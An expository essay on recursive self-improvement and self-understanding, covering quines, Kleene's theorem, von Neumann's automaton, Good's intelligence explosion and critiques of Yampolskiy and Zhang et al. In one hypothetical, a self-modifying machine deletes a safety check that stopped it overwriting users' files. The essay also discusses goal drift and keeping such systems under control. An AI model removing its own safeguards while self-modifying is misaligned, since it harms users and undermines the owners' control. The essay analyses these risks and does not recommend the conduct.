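# Can a system improve itself by understanding itself only in parts?

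## Simulating oneself, describing oneself and understanding oneself

A machine improves itself when it writes a change to itself, or designs a successor, and the result performs better than its predecessor. The subject has become practical since AI laboratories began to build agents that revise their own prompts, tools, memory and even parameters. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) calls this shift "decisive". An older objection is that redesigning a system seems to require understanding it, and many people have argued that no system can fully understand itself. The usual answer is that full understanding is unnecessary, because a system can examine one part at a time and write a change to that part.

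*Ask LW*, a question posted to the forum LessWrong, describes an argument made by the poster's religious friend that people could never fully understand or replicate human intelligence, even if materialism were true. The friend reasoned that a physical system would have to use resources inside itself to understand itself, and that this rules out full understanding. The idea seems to be that those resources are also part of what needs explaining, so something is always left unexplained.

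The poster answered by imagining a much larger co-brain, attached to the original brain, that perceives everything the original does, then a co-co-brain that perceives the co-brain, and so on. A brain with n such layers is "n-self-aware". Since one can always add another layer, the poster called any brain-like system "ω-self-aware", after the symbol for the first infinite number. But with any finite number of layers, nothing perceives the top one. The poster saw this, and replied that people understand the natural numbers without having written them all down. People understand them through a short rule that generates them, rather than by building them up one at a time, and such a rule is a description. The reply works only by switching from one sense of "understand" to another, and the friend's objection depends on a similar switch.

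### What the objection runs together

Self-simulation is running a model of oneself that reproduces one's computation step by step. A self-description is a stored text, such as source code or a blueprint, that specifies the system without running it. Self-observation is any reading a system takes of its own code, memory, logs or behaviour, however partial. Understanding is harder to define. A self-model is a representation of oneself, possibly much simplified, that is used to predict one's behaviour. For redesign, understanding oneself means having a self-model good enough to predict what a given change would do. A system can have any of these without the others; for example, a photocopier with its wiring diagram taped inside the lid has a self-description but no understanding of itself.

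The objection also does not distinguish a machine's program, the fixed instructions it follows, from its state, the full contents of its memory at one moment. Suppose a machine with one gigabyte of memory, which is eight billion bits, reserves one kilobyte for its other work and uses the rest to store an exact record of the whole gigabyte. The record is then 8,000 bits shorter than the memory it records. There are fewer possible records than possible states, so at least two states must share a record, and anyone reading that record cannot tell which of them the machine was in. Compression can shrink a memory that is mostly zeros, but no method shrinks every state.

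The program, however, takes up only 0.001 per cent of the memory if it is ten kilobytes long. The machine can hold a spare copy, read and edit it, compare the edited version with the original, and still have more than 99.99 per cent of its memory free.

Physicists and philosophers have proved results about state that go well beyond this counting argument. Thomas Breuer's *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) shows that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system containing that observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or at random. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* reaches a similar conclusion by a diagonal argument, which applies an observer's powers to the observer itself. Whether an observer perfectly observes a given property is a fact about its state. The observer cannot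 perfectly observe that fact about itself, even by examining an identical system in the same state, so it cannot perfectly observe its own state.

So the friend was right about something. But these theorems concern the whole of the present state. They leave a system free to read its program, or part of its state, or a complete record of its state an hour ago on an outside disk. (The machine and the disk together make a larger system, which again has a state that it cannot record in full. An engineer hunting for a bug will rarely care.)

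Simulation takes time as well as memory. If the machine tried to simulate everything it is doing, it would also have to simulate the simulation, then the simulation of that, and so on, falling further and further behind. It can simulate less, though, for example by running a copy of its ten-kilobyte program on a small test input for a million steps and comparing the output with the expected one.

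A machine can also simulate one larger than itself. In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann recalled Alan Turing's surprising proof that one fixed machine can do everything that any other machine can do, even one twice its size and complexity, provided that it receives a description of the machine it is to imitate. Von Neumann compared this ability to reading a dictionary and a grammar and following their instructions. The description contains the extra complexity, and the fixed machine needs a longer tape and more time.

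A ten-kilobyte program makes self-description look easier than it is for larger systems. A large language model's behavior depends mostly on its parameters, the numbers set by training, and a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. The computer running it may not have room for a second copy in working memory, but a disk does, and the file on the disk, together with the code that runs it, is a complete self-description. That description is of little use by itself, because an engineer who reads the numbers one after another learns almost nothing about which of them to change.

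### Programs that use their own text

A program of finite length can contain a full description of itself. It might seem to need infinite length, because its text would have to include a copy of that text, which would have to include another copy, and so on. One of the first people to reply to the forum post asked whether the friend had ever written a quine, a program that takes no input and prints its own source code. Here is one in Python that is 40 characters long.

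```
c = 'c = %r\nprint(c %% c)'
print(c % c)
```

The first line stores a template under the name `c`. The template is a sketch of the whole program, with `%r` marking where a quoted piece of text goes. Inside the template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for an ordinary percent sign.

The second line fills the hole in the template with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The output starts with `c = ` and the quoted template, which together reproduce the program's first line exactly. After the line break, the template's doubled percent sign is printed as a single one, which gives `print(c % c)`, the program's second line.

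There is no infinite regress because the template has a gap where a copy of itself would go. The program uses this short text both as a pattern to follow and as a string of characters to copy, and together the two uses produce the program's full text.

The logician Stephen Kleene published the general result in 1938. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), by Neil Jones, remarks that Kleene had in essence constructed a self-reproducing program, long before anyone had built a computer to run it on, and that computer scientists have been rediscovering the trick ever since. To state his second recursion theorem, give every program a number that encodes its text, and write φ_n for the function that program n computes. Let f be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and always returns the text of some program. Then there is a program e for which

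φ_e = φ_f(e)

In words: however one chooses to transform programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. The texts of e and f(e) may differ. What agrees is their behaviour, on every input, including the inputs on which they never halt. (Textbooks often credit this form to Hartley Rogers. Kleene's own version and this one each follow from the other.)

The proof uses the same construction as the quine. For any number n, let d(n) be the following program: "Run program n on the number n. If that yields a number m, run program m on the input." We can write down the text of d(n) without running anything, so d is computable. Let v be the program that, given x, computes f(d(x)), and set e = d(v). By the definition of d, program e first runs v on v, which yields f(d(v)), or f(e). It then runs program f(e) on its input, so e behaves just as f(e) does.

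The theorem can be applied to any computation that takes a program's text as input, such as printing it, counting its characters, searching it for a slow loop or writing an amended version. Let f turn each text x into the program "carry out this computation on x". The theorem then gives a program e that behaves like "carry out this computation on e", so for every such computation, some program can carry it out on its own text.

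Mathematicians use this freely. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) applies Kleene's idea to tilings of the plane. It constructs a set of tiles that simulates itself, with large blocks of tiles acting as single tiles. The construction needs a program that refers to the finished tile set, but the tile set must contain the program. According to the paper, there is "no chicken-and-egg paradox", since one can write the program's instructions before knowing its full text.

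Even self-simulation is possible if the number of steps is limited. Zhang and colleagues take the task to be "run program x for at most T steps", and the theorem then yields a program that simulates itself for up to T steps. Without this limit, the program would simulate itself simulating itself, and so on, and would never return an answer. As they point out, the construction proves that such a program exists but is no evidence that any language model contains one.

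Programmers consider it cheating for a quine to read its own source file, but a self-improving system, such as an AI agent that edits its own code, is free to do so. Kleene's theorem shows that logic doesn't forbid a program from obtaining and using its own full text. The theorem doesn't help decide which edit to make. A program that has its full text but no understanding of what any line is for is like a photocopier, which can reproduce a page without understanding it.

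### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Von Neumann reached the same structure from a different direction in the late 1940s. According to Zhang and colleagues, he wanted to resolve the apparent paradox that artificial machines make things simpler than themselves, while living organisms reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. He imagined an automaton in a reservoir with many elementary parts floating in it, for which about a dozen kinds of part would be enough, and asked whether one could build the automaton to assemble another exactly like itself.

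His design has these components:

- A constructor, A, which takes a blueprint of any automaton and builds that automaton from the floating parts.
- A copier, B, which takes any blueprint and makes a duplicate, with no more insight than a machine that copies punched tape.
- A controller, C, which has A build the automaton in the blueprint, has B copy the blueprint, inserts the copy into the new automaton and sets the result loose.

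Von Neumann called the combination of the constructor A, the copier B and the controller C simply D. He then wrote a blueprint of D, called I_D, and put it into D to form the automaton E, which reproduces itself. The constructor reads I_D and builds a new D, the copier duplicates I_D, and the controller puts the copy into the new D, making another E.

Von Neumann's machine uses its blueprint in two ways. It reads the blueprint, which describes only D, to build the offspring, and it copies the blueprint into the offspring without interpreting it. If the machine only read the blueprint, the blueprint would have to describe everything in the offspring, including the offspring's blueprint. It would therefore have to contain a full description of itself, and no finite blueprint built on that plan is large enough. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the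 general rule that the description cannot describe itself, so the machine has to copy it as well as interpret it. Von Neumann noted that "no vicious circle is involved", because D exists before anyone writes I_D, and adding I_D changes nothing in D. The quine uses its template in the same two ways.

An extension of the scheme bears directly on improvement by parts. It replaces the blueprint I_D with one that describes both D and a further automaton F, so the machine reproduces itself and also builds F. A random change to the section for F leaves reproduction intact, and every descendant builds the altered F. Changes elsewhere in the blueprint are usually lethal. One region can therefore be altered safely without regard to the rest, because of how the designer laid out the machine rather than because of anything the machine knows. Whether real AI systems have such regions is an empirical question.

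Von Neumann thought that I_D does roughly the work of a gene, but that a natural gene probably holds only "general pointers, general cues" and not a complete description of what it helps to build. In the discussion after his paper, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch said he envied von Neumann for having blueprints of his machines. A psychiatrist faces a machine with no blueprint and does not know exactly what it is supposed to do. The word "self-knowledge" tends to blur the difference between having a blueprint and lacking one. Software usually has its blueprint available, while a brain does not. A neural network falls in between, with a perfect record of its parts but no account of what they are for.

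Von Neumann also argued that automata below some minimum level of "complication", a term he never defined exactly, can produce only automata less complicated than themselves, while those above it can reproduce themselves or construct "higher entities". Zhang and colleagues propose an analogous "introspection threshold" for AI systems. Von Neumann's argument doesn't involve introspection. His self-reproducing automaton E crosses the threshold with a blueprint, a builder and a copier, and has no self-model it could use to make predictions.

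### Recursive self-improvement

A self-reproducing machine makes another of the same kind. Recursive self-improvement makes a system better and also raises its ability to make further improvements. A program that rewrites its sorting routine to run faster has improved itself. If it also relies on sorting when it searches for its next rewrite, so that the search goes faster too, the improvement is recursive. Zhang and colleagues adopt a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that separates three cases: changing one's code with no necessary gain, as some computer viruses do; improving performance within a fixed method, with diminishing returns; and improving the capacity to improve. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the third.

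The classic argument that such a process could run away comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* opens with this passage and notes that many writers have since questioned it.

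Good's argument does not include self-understanding as a premise. His machine designs better machines because it is a better designer than any human, and human designers routinely build things they understand only in part. The argument relies heavily on his definition of the machine, by which it excels at every intellectual task, including design. But the definition does not establish that each round of design makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder, and without that the word "explosion" has little support. Good did think that people would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, before they could design the first ultraintelligent machine, but this is a much weaker requirement than understanding everything about them.

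### What partial understanding might suffice for

The claim that understanding in parts is enough is incomplete until someone specifies what it is enough for. People on both sides of the dispute have had at least four different things in mind.

They may mean enough understanding for a single improvement. The gigabyte machine times its own routines, finds that one loop takes up most of its running time, rewrites the loop and runs faster. One such success establishes the claim, and the objection in its plain form would have to rule out even one.

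Understanding oneself may mean understanding enough to change any part of oneself. This ability is called complete self-modification, and it includes rewriting the code that does the rewriting. Kleene's theorem guarantees it in a limited sense, because a program with access to its own text can print any edited version of that text. Making changes that leave the program working is much harder. A system that examines every part in turn, but never the whole at once, could still miss a fault that arises only from the way two parts interact.

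They may mean enough for compounding improvement, where each successor is better than the last at producing the next. Good's argument needs this sense. The ability to change any part of itself does not guarantee that a system's improvements will compound, since it might be free to rewrite every line and find nothing worth rewriting after a few rounds. Nor is that ability strictly necessary, since a system that could edit only its own search procedure might keep improving for a long time.

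Or they may mean enough to preserve the system's goals, so that the successor still pursues what the original pursued. A change can pass every test of ability and still alter those goals. Suppose the gigabyte machine speeds itself up by deleting a check that it mistook for dead code, and that check had kept it from overwriting its users' files. The machine is now better at its task but no longer behaves as its owners wanted. Good attached a similar condition to his remark about the last invention, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

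## The view that a system must model itself completely

The friend in the forum post offered little more than a hunch about resources. Others have argued in more detail that a system needs a complete model of itself before it can redesign itself or keep doing so, and some have proved theorems. Most of their arguments concern exact simulation and have much less force against a system that only has to read its own text, but a few raise problems that having the text doesn't solve.

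### Hayek's argument from classification

The oldest of these arguments appears in *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on psychology by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations. He held that explaining something means building a model of it from elements whose behaviour is already known. Someone with such a model can tell which elements a result depends on and how the result would change if one of them were different. Redesigning a system requires this knowledge, so a limit on explanation could also limit redesign.

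Hayek treated model-building as a kind of classification and measured an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to. If an object can either belong or not belong to each of n classes, there are 2^n possible combinations. A device that classifies the objects needs a different response for each combination, so ten classes require 1,024 responses. A classifier is therefore always more complex than the things it classifies, and Hayek concluded that it can never explain "objects of its own kind, or of its own degree of complexity".

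His argument is flawed because he measured objects by the categories they fall under, but devices by the responses they could give. In one of his examples, a machine sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, while the machine must respond differently to many lengths. But the machine also has a length, and it could measure another machine of the same make as easily as a rod. It fails to explain the second machine only if the explanation must cover everything that machine might do with every rod, and if the first machine must have a separate response ready for every machine that could take the second one's place. No device has that many responses, for the same reason that the gigabyte machine cannot keep a distinct record of every state of its memory. A system redesigning itself has to represent only one device, and it can do so with a text that it works through over time.

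Hayek's other example is a calculator that displays numbers up to 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that add up to 999,999,999 and 499,999,999 pairs that add up to 999,999,998. These two counts together already equal the largest number the calculator can display, so it cannot display the number of calculations it can perform. But this limit applies only to a single display. The calculator can show the results of 250,000,000,000,000,000 sums of two different numbers, and anyone with the calculator and a pencil can work out that total in two halves of nine digits each.

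Hayek also allowed that people can understand the brain in general terms, which he called an "explanation of the principle". Most people can explain in this way how a clockwork turns its hands at constant speed, though nobody can say exactly how fast a particular clock will run before building it. He warned that knowing the principle is often not enough to build the thing. Still, clockmakers have managed by building the clock, timing it and adjusting it.

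### Yampolskiy's arguments from self-reference

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) collected many objections to recursive self-improvement but didn't claim that they settle the matter. He expected the debate to continue until someone finds an insurmountable obstacle or builds a system that improves itself recursively.

He called one objection the "Munchausen obstacle", after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The objection is that the simplest system capable of recursive self-improvement may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. And if understanding a more complex system takes exponentially more intelligence, a system that begins by understanding itself completely could lose that ability as it improves.

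The squirrel is weak evidence, because squirrels don't understand other things, such as bicycles, either. Yampolskiy's human example is better, because people have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still don't know how it gives rise to their intelligence. *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), a discussion on the mailing list SL4, uses biology to argue the opposite. It says that evolution used only about 10^7 bits of genetic information to produce brains that can learn 10^9 bits, so a brain could hold its own code a hundred times over, and its capacity doesn't prevent it from understanding that code. The figures do show that a brain has room for its code, but Yampolskiy is right that storing the code is far from understanding it.

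Whether the difficulty grows exponentially depends on how the parts of a system interact. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts, and a system of 1,000 has 499,500, so if only pairs mattered, a tenfold increase in size would mean about a hundred times as much to check. If every group of parts could interact in its own way, the larger system would have 2^1,000 groups, too many to check. If each part affects only a handful of others, the work grows roughly in proportion to size. Yampolskiy gave no evidence for any of these patterns. He was also writing about *complete* self-analysis, and losing that ability stops improvement only if improvement requires it.

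His argument about memory is closer to the friend's. He wrote that a system needs all its memory to model itself, which leaves none for recording the result. He also wrote that any outside memory it writes to becomes part of the system and must be modelled too. This is true of an exact, current record of everything in memory, but the gigabyte machine avoids this regress if it models only its ten-kilobyte program.

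Yampolskiy also suggested that an intelligent system may be computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no quicker way to find out what it will do than to go through its steps. An agent like this could not predict its own thoughts without first thinking them. He inferred that such a system "can't simulate running its own source code", but this doesn't follow. Irreducibility rules out only shortcuts, so the system could still simulate itself by reproducing every step, which would take at least as long as the original run and usually longer. For example, a program can run an edited copy of itself on a test input and wait for the answer.

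Some improvements do not require this kind of prediction. A programmer can prove that two sorting routines put every list in the same order, and that one needs fewer steps, without knowing which lists the program will sort or what it will do with them afterwards. Switching to the faster routine will speed up the program even if its future behavior is as irreducible as Yampolskiy supposed.

He also suggested treating intelligence as a physical resource, so that a system producing more of its own would be like a perpetual motion machine. But no one has found a conservation law for intelligence like the one for energy, and a computer draws electricity from outside while it rewrites its software.

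### Whether a program can write a more capable one

Yampolskiy also sketched a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose that a program R cannot solve some problem X, but R modifies itself and the new version solves X. The modification was then part of the process of solving X, so R could solve X after all, which contradicts the assumption. Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent is already as capable as the agent it produces. The SL4 discussion contains nearly the same sentence and adds that an agent that could reliably *test* a more intelligent agent would already be that smart.

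The proof uses "can" both for what a system can do within a set time as it stands and for what it can do eventually, after any changes it makes to itself. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever learn Russian. If a student who cannot read Russian takes a three-year course and then reads Chekhov, the course counts as part of the process of reading Chekhov, so the student could read Russian all along. That is true in the sense that the student was able to learn, but the student could not have read a page of Chekhov on the first morning. Similarly, a program may be unable to solve a scheduling problem within an hour, spend a night rewriting its search routine, and then solve the problem in forty minutes the next day.

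Self-improvement still cannot enlarge the set of problems that a universal machine can solve in principle. Given unlimited time and memory, such a machine can already compute whatever any successor could, because it can simulate the successor. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* considers the objection that there is no point in a machine building successors if it can build only those it could simulate. It answers that the successor can run much faster when built than when simulated. Since nobody has unlimited time, this speed is most of what people want from a better machine.

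A related argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, also called algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. *Complexity and Intelligence* calls "complexity" a dangerous word in this debate because it also brings to mind an impressive machine with incomprehensibly many gears. Yampolskiy reported the claim that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, a shorter version of his survey, traced this claim to a message that Matt Mahoney sent to the SL4 list in June 2008.

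The claim is nearly right. If program P, with no outside input, outputs program Q, then "run P" is a description of Q. Writing K for complexity, this gives

K(Q) ≤ K(P) + c

where c is the small, fixed length of the instruction to run P and keep the output. But small amounts can add up. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc. A machine outputs a copy of itself that is identical except for a model number, which is higher by one. The machine and its descendants form an infinite set of different machines. There are only finitely many programs of any given length or less, so only finitely many machines can have a complexity no greater than the first machine's. Some descendants must be more complex than their ancestor.

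The complexity of successive machines grows very slowly, however. Anyone who has the first machine and the number n can produce the nth machine by running the process n − 1 times. The complexity of the nth machine therefore exceeds that of the first by little more than the number of bits needed to write n, which is about 20 for the millionth generation and 30 for the billionth. Mahoney later proved a similar bound for recursive self-improvement. According to Yampolskiy, he showed that if each program in a series writes the next, and each does better than the last at reaching a fixed goal, the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Yampolskiy took this to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

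That conclusion holds for a system that receives no information from outside. A program that reads a gigabyte of new measurements and stores them in its successor can add up to eight billion bits of complexity in one step. Complexity is also a poor measure of ability. De Blanc's machines become more complex without becoming better at anything, and a gigabyte of random noise is about as complex as a gigabyte can be. Ability can also rise with almost no increase in complexity. For example, a short program that plays noughts and crosses by searching through all 255,168 possible games can use the same search to write a table of the best move in every position. Its successor can look moves up in the table, so it replies at once, though its complexity is at most a small constant higher. Kolmogorov complexity does not measure this kind of improvement because it does not depend on running time.

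### Predicting one's own output

Self-prediction has limits. Suppose a program called Predict returns a 0 or a 1 for every program text, and is right about every program that prints a 0 or a 1. We can then write a program called Contrary that obtains its own text by Kleene's method, runs Predict on that text and prints the digit that Predict did not return. Predict is wrong about Contrary, so Predict cannot exist.

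An onlooker can run the same forecasting program on Contrary, see a 1, and correctly predict that Contrary will print 0. A forecast fails only when Contrary obtains it in time to use it, because its programmer made it do the opposite of whatever forecast it obtains. Contrary also cannot predict its output by simulating itself, because self-simulation without a step limit never returns an answer.

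The logician Kurt Gödel noticed the same problem with people. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) quotes notes of a conversation in which he held that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a mischievous person who learned it could act to negate it. Gödel concluded that the theory exists and that no mischievous person will learn it. He added that people who knew themselves completely would have no reason to defy its predictions, because people don't deliberately do the opposite of what they want. Most self-improving systems would presumably also have nothing to gain from proving predictions of their own behaviour wrong.

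Calude and colleagues also prove that no universal computer can predict the result of every computation in less time than the computation takes. Of all the programs that make the computer produce a given output, some program is the fastest. If the computer could predict that program's output before the program finished, the prediction would itself be a faster program for the same output, which is impossible. This limit hardly matters for most engineering, because a programmer who wants to know how a patched program behaves can run it and wait for the result.

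Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine cannot answer every question about its own future, even in a deterministic world. The physicist David Wolpert later proved that no device can correctly predict everything about a universe that contains it. Breuer's theorem shows that an observer also cannot capture everything about the present state of a system that contains it. Under all these results, a system can still be right about a great deal, including the effect of a particular change to its code.

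Calude and colleagues, drawing on von Neumann, distinguish between a self-description that an outside agent supplies and one that the system works out by inspecting itself. A finite system can store a supplied description and use it to simulate itself, but in general it cannot obtain that description by inspection. This is a problem for a brain but not for software that comes with its program text.

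### A program that simulates, evaluates and modifies itself

Zhang and colleagues have built the most developed version of the view that self-improvement requires self-simulation. As the previous section explained, Kleene's theorem yields a program that simulates itself for up to T steps. They put this self-simulator into a loop. The program reads its own text, simulates itself for at most T steps and keeps a trace, which is a record of the states that the simulated machine went through. An evaluator, V, turns the trace into a verdict, such as a score. A modifier, M, takes the verdict and the original text and writes the next version. If e is the present text and f_T is the simulator, the next text is

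e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

The computer then runs e′, which goes through the same loop, and so on.

To get the first such program, Zhang and colleagues apply Kleene's theorem directly to the combined procedure of simulating, evaluating and modifying. Taken literally, this gives a program that behaves exactly like its own modified version, so the modification doesn't change what the program computes. The error is easy to fix. The program they want does exist, and they can get it by applying the theorem instead to a procedure that turns each text x into the program "compute the modified version of x and output it".

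The trace also leaves out part of the loop. The simulated copy begins as the original did, by reading its text and starting to simulate itself for T steps. If the simulator spends at least one step on each step it reproduces, as ordinary simulators do, this will take the copy more than T steps, but the original stops it at step T. The trace therefore ends before the copy has evaluated or modified anything, however large T is. To find out how its evaluator works, the program would have to run the evaluator separately on a trial input. Even a system built around simulating itself whole would have to examine some of its parts one at a time.

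### What the completeness and necessity theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues prove several theorems about programs of this kind, three of which concern how much a system must know about itself. Such a program has a body, which does the work, and a description of the body, from which the program can reconstruct its full text. The body includes a kernel that runs the loop, a block of settings that names the evaluator and the modifier, and a payload that can hold anything.

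Theorem A1 states that any such program can reach every possible text through a finite chain of self-modifications, and that every program in the chain, except perhaps the last, can still run the loop. In the proof, a modifier steps the payload through all possible strings, shortest first, until the payload contains the target text, and then a final modifier outputs that text. The evaluator accepts everything. Starting from an empty payload, the program would go through more than 10^24,000 strings before it reached a target of ten kilobytes. The theorem covers every text, including texts that crash immediately.

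The proof also has a gap. Under the paper's definition, a program modifies itself with the evaluator and modifier stored in it, so each program has exactly one successor. A program whose stored modifier returns the text unchanged will never become anything else. The proof avoids this problem by inserting the counting modifier, and later the final one, from outside. It therefore shows only that someone who can choose the modifier at each step can steer the program to any text, which is less than the theorem claims.

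A lemma from Zhang and colleagues on replacing the kernel is more useful. The kernel is awkward to change because it carries out the changes, so the program replaces it in three partial edits, each of which leaves a working version. The program first stores a new kernel in its payload as inert data, then changes a pointer so that the next version starts from the new kernel, and finally overwrites the old one.

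Theorem A2 is the one that would support the view that a system needs a complete self-description. It concerns "complete directed self-modification", the ability to work out and carry out any edit to any region of one's own text while leaving the rest alone. The theorem states that a finite system with this ability must contain a complete description of its own body and machinery to read it, provided that nothing outside supplies the system with its code. (Read strictly, the definition also requires the system to keep this ability after every such edit. Nothing could do that, since one of the edits fills the whole text with zeros. Presumably the authors had in mind edits that leave a working program.)

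The key lemma concerns an edit that changes nothing. The successor must then match the original symbol for symbol, so the system must output its own full text, which requires a complete self-description in some form. Since no finite text can contain a full copy of itself, the system must store that description in a form that generates the text, as a quine does.

This assumes that a system changes itself by writing out a whole successor, and many systems don't. A program can change byte 5,000 of its own code by giving the address and the new value. It doesn't need to be able to reproduce the other bytes, because they stay as they are. For such a program, making the empty edit means doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues mention in-place updating when they discuss the kernel, but their lemma doesn't cover it.

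Even where the lemma holds, it shows only that the program must be able to output its own code. A quine can do that without simulating anything or predicting what any edit would do. Theorem A2 doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that sustained self-improvement requires a complete *functional* self-model, one that represents how the system processes inputs, makes errors and responds to its own modifications. The theorem also doesn't cover a system that improves itself by changing only some of its regions.

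### Supplied code and autonomy

On an ordinary computer, a program can often read its own source file or the memory that holds its instructions. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system needs no internal self-description if its environment gives it its own code, whether through a hardware instruction or an operator who feeds a model its parameters. But they say that its self-modification is then not autonomous, because it depends on outside support.

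Zhang and colleagues are right about the dependence, and it matters in practice because an operator who supplies access to the file can also withdraw it. But the dependence concerns who controls the file and has little to do with how much the system understands. The verdict also changes with where we draw the system's boundary. Zhang and colleagues note that copying a file depends on an operating system, and that designers must decide which functions belong to the self-describing program and which to its surroundings. If we count the disk and the operating system as part of the system, then the system reads the file by itself, even though the program has learned nothing new about its own workings.

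### Foresight and the threshold conjecture

Theorem A3 concerns foresight. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it meets a given standard of performance, if some programs meet the standard and others don't, and if meeting it depends only on what a program outputs for each input. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy also used against self-improvement. Suppose that a program that never answers fails the standard. For any program X, we can write a second program that first runs X and then, if X stops, behaves like some program that meets the standard. The second program meets the standard exactly when X stops, so a procedure that could always judge the second program could always tell whether X stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do that.

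The proof is sound, but it applies just as much to a system with complete self-knowledge. Even a program with its full text and unlimited time can't decide every case. The theorem also doesn't count greater speed as an important improvement. Its standard depends only on outputs, so a sorting program that takes a second is no better than one that takes a year if both sort correctly. And a system doesn't have to judge every possible successor, since it can reject any change it can't check. Zhang and colleagues restrict their evaluator to what happens within T steps, so it can always reach a decision, but it misses faults that first appear after step T.

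Their "introspection threshold" conjecture goes further than the theorems. Formally, they conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if its first self-improving program has the architecture described above. Informally, they suggest that errors accumulate and performance stalls or declines below some critical level of self-modelling, while each round brings a real gain at or above it. They add that the architecture doesn't guarantee better performance, and they leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual.

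The theorems give this conjecture little support. A system that can rewrite any region of itself may still be unable to keep finding improvements, and it can store a description of itself without being able to simulate itself. The paper's account of von Neumann's automaton even suggests a counterexample, a lineage that can become more sophisticated although none of its members simulates itself. The automaton's offspring inherit random changes to an extra module that it carries, and Zhang and colleagues say that this process can produce more sophisticated automata.

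They judge that present language models have not crossed the threshold, partly because a model's parameters are numerical. In their view, this makes self-reference through the parameters approximate, with small errors that compound with each round. But a computer stores parameters as finite strings of bits and can copy them exactly. Their argument about size is stronger. A model's parameters are orders of magnitude larger than its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so it would have to read them in portions or rely on other programs to search and summarise them.

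Any partial self-model leaves things out, and Zhang and colleagues' warning about this is harder to answer than their theorems. Their examples include a "self-card", which is a record that a system keeps of its own abilities and failures, and detectors that pick out particular features of its internal activity. These capture only a few dimensions of a very complicated system, so a system that relies on them to improve itself may neglect behaviour they don't represent. Suppose an assistant's self-card tracks accuracy and speed on questions in English. A new search routine improves both figures but makes the assistant much worse at answering in Welsh. The card doesn't record the loss, so the next round of changes builds on the new routine. Yampolskiy had a similar worry, that bugs which don't visibly harm performance may accumulate over generations until the system breaks down or misjudges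 its own successors.

A complete copy of the assistant's code and parameters would not necessarily reveal that it is worse at Welsh, since no line of the copy records this. Someone could find out by testing the assistant in Welsh, but only if they thought to test that language.

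## The view that understanding in parts is enough

Some of the people who replied to the forum post agreed with the friend that a brain cannot simulate itself completely, but they denied that building or improving a mind requires a complete simulation. On this view, a mind can improve itself much as a mechanic can repair a car's brakes without knowing how its radio works. The analogy holds only if the parts of a mind are about as independent as brakes and radios.

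### Replies to the objection

One commenter in *Ask LW* rejected the friend's premise that people must fully understand the human brain before they can create intelligence, comparing it to claiming that nobody can write an operating system without fully understanding Microsoft Windows. The commenter also rejected the premise that a brain must rely only on its own resources to understand something. People use pen and paper to solve mathematical problems, the commenter argued, so a brain only has to understand intelligence "in pieces", well enough to write useful programs or equations that it can tackle one at a time.

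The comparison with Windows doesn't help much with self-modification. A new operating system need not contain any of Windows, while a system that changes itself usually keeps most of its old parts, and the new part has to work with them. A better example is multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand, which takes 64 single-digit multiplications, and nobody keeps all 64 results in mind. But this works because the rules of long multiplication guarantee that correct pieces produce a correct answer, and nobody has a comparable guarantee for the parts of a mind.

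Another commenter pointed to the gas laws. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 25,000 billion billion molecules, but anyone who knows the gas laws can predict, without tracking any of them, that halving the air's volume at the same temperature will double its pressure. The commenter thought most people would say that these laws show more understanding of a gas than a complete simulation would. Understanding a system, in this sense, means finding out which of its features matter for a given purpose. The commenter admitted that nobody yet knew whether the brain has any laws like these.

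One participant in a related discussion claimed that no system can understand itself because the understanding would always evade itself. Another objected that people shouldn't say "understanding" when they mean "containing a simulation". An AI that reads its own source code can draw useful conclusions from it without running it. For instance, it might notice that a routine sorts a list that another routine has already sorted, and this partial knowledge is enough for an improvement.

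The most detailed reply described an agent whose mind consists of separate modules, with source code, documentation and even some proofs of correctness. A few modules are black boxes, such as a neural network that does some job reliably for reasons nobody knows. Each black box is labeled with its job and a note that the other modules depend on it only to do that job. This agent might not want to experiment on itself directly, but it could start a new copy of itself with the store of facts increased from 4 gigabytes to 8, and see whether the copy worked.

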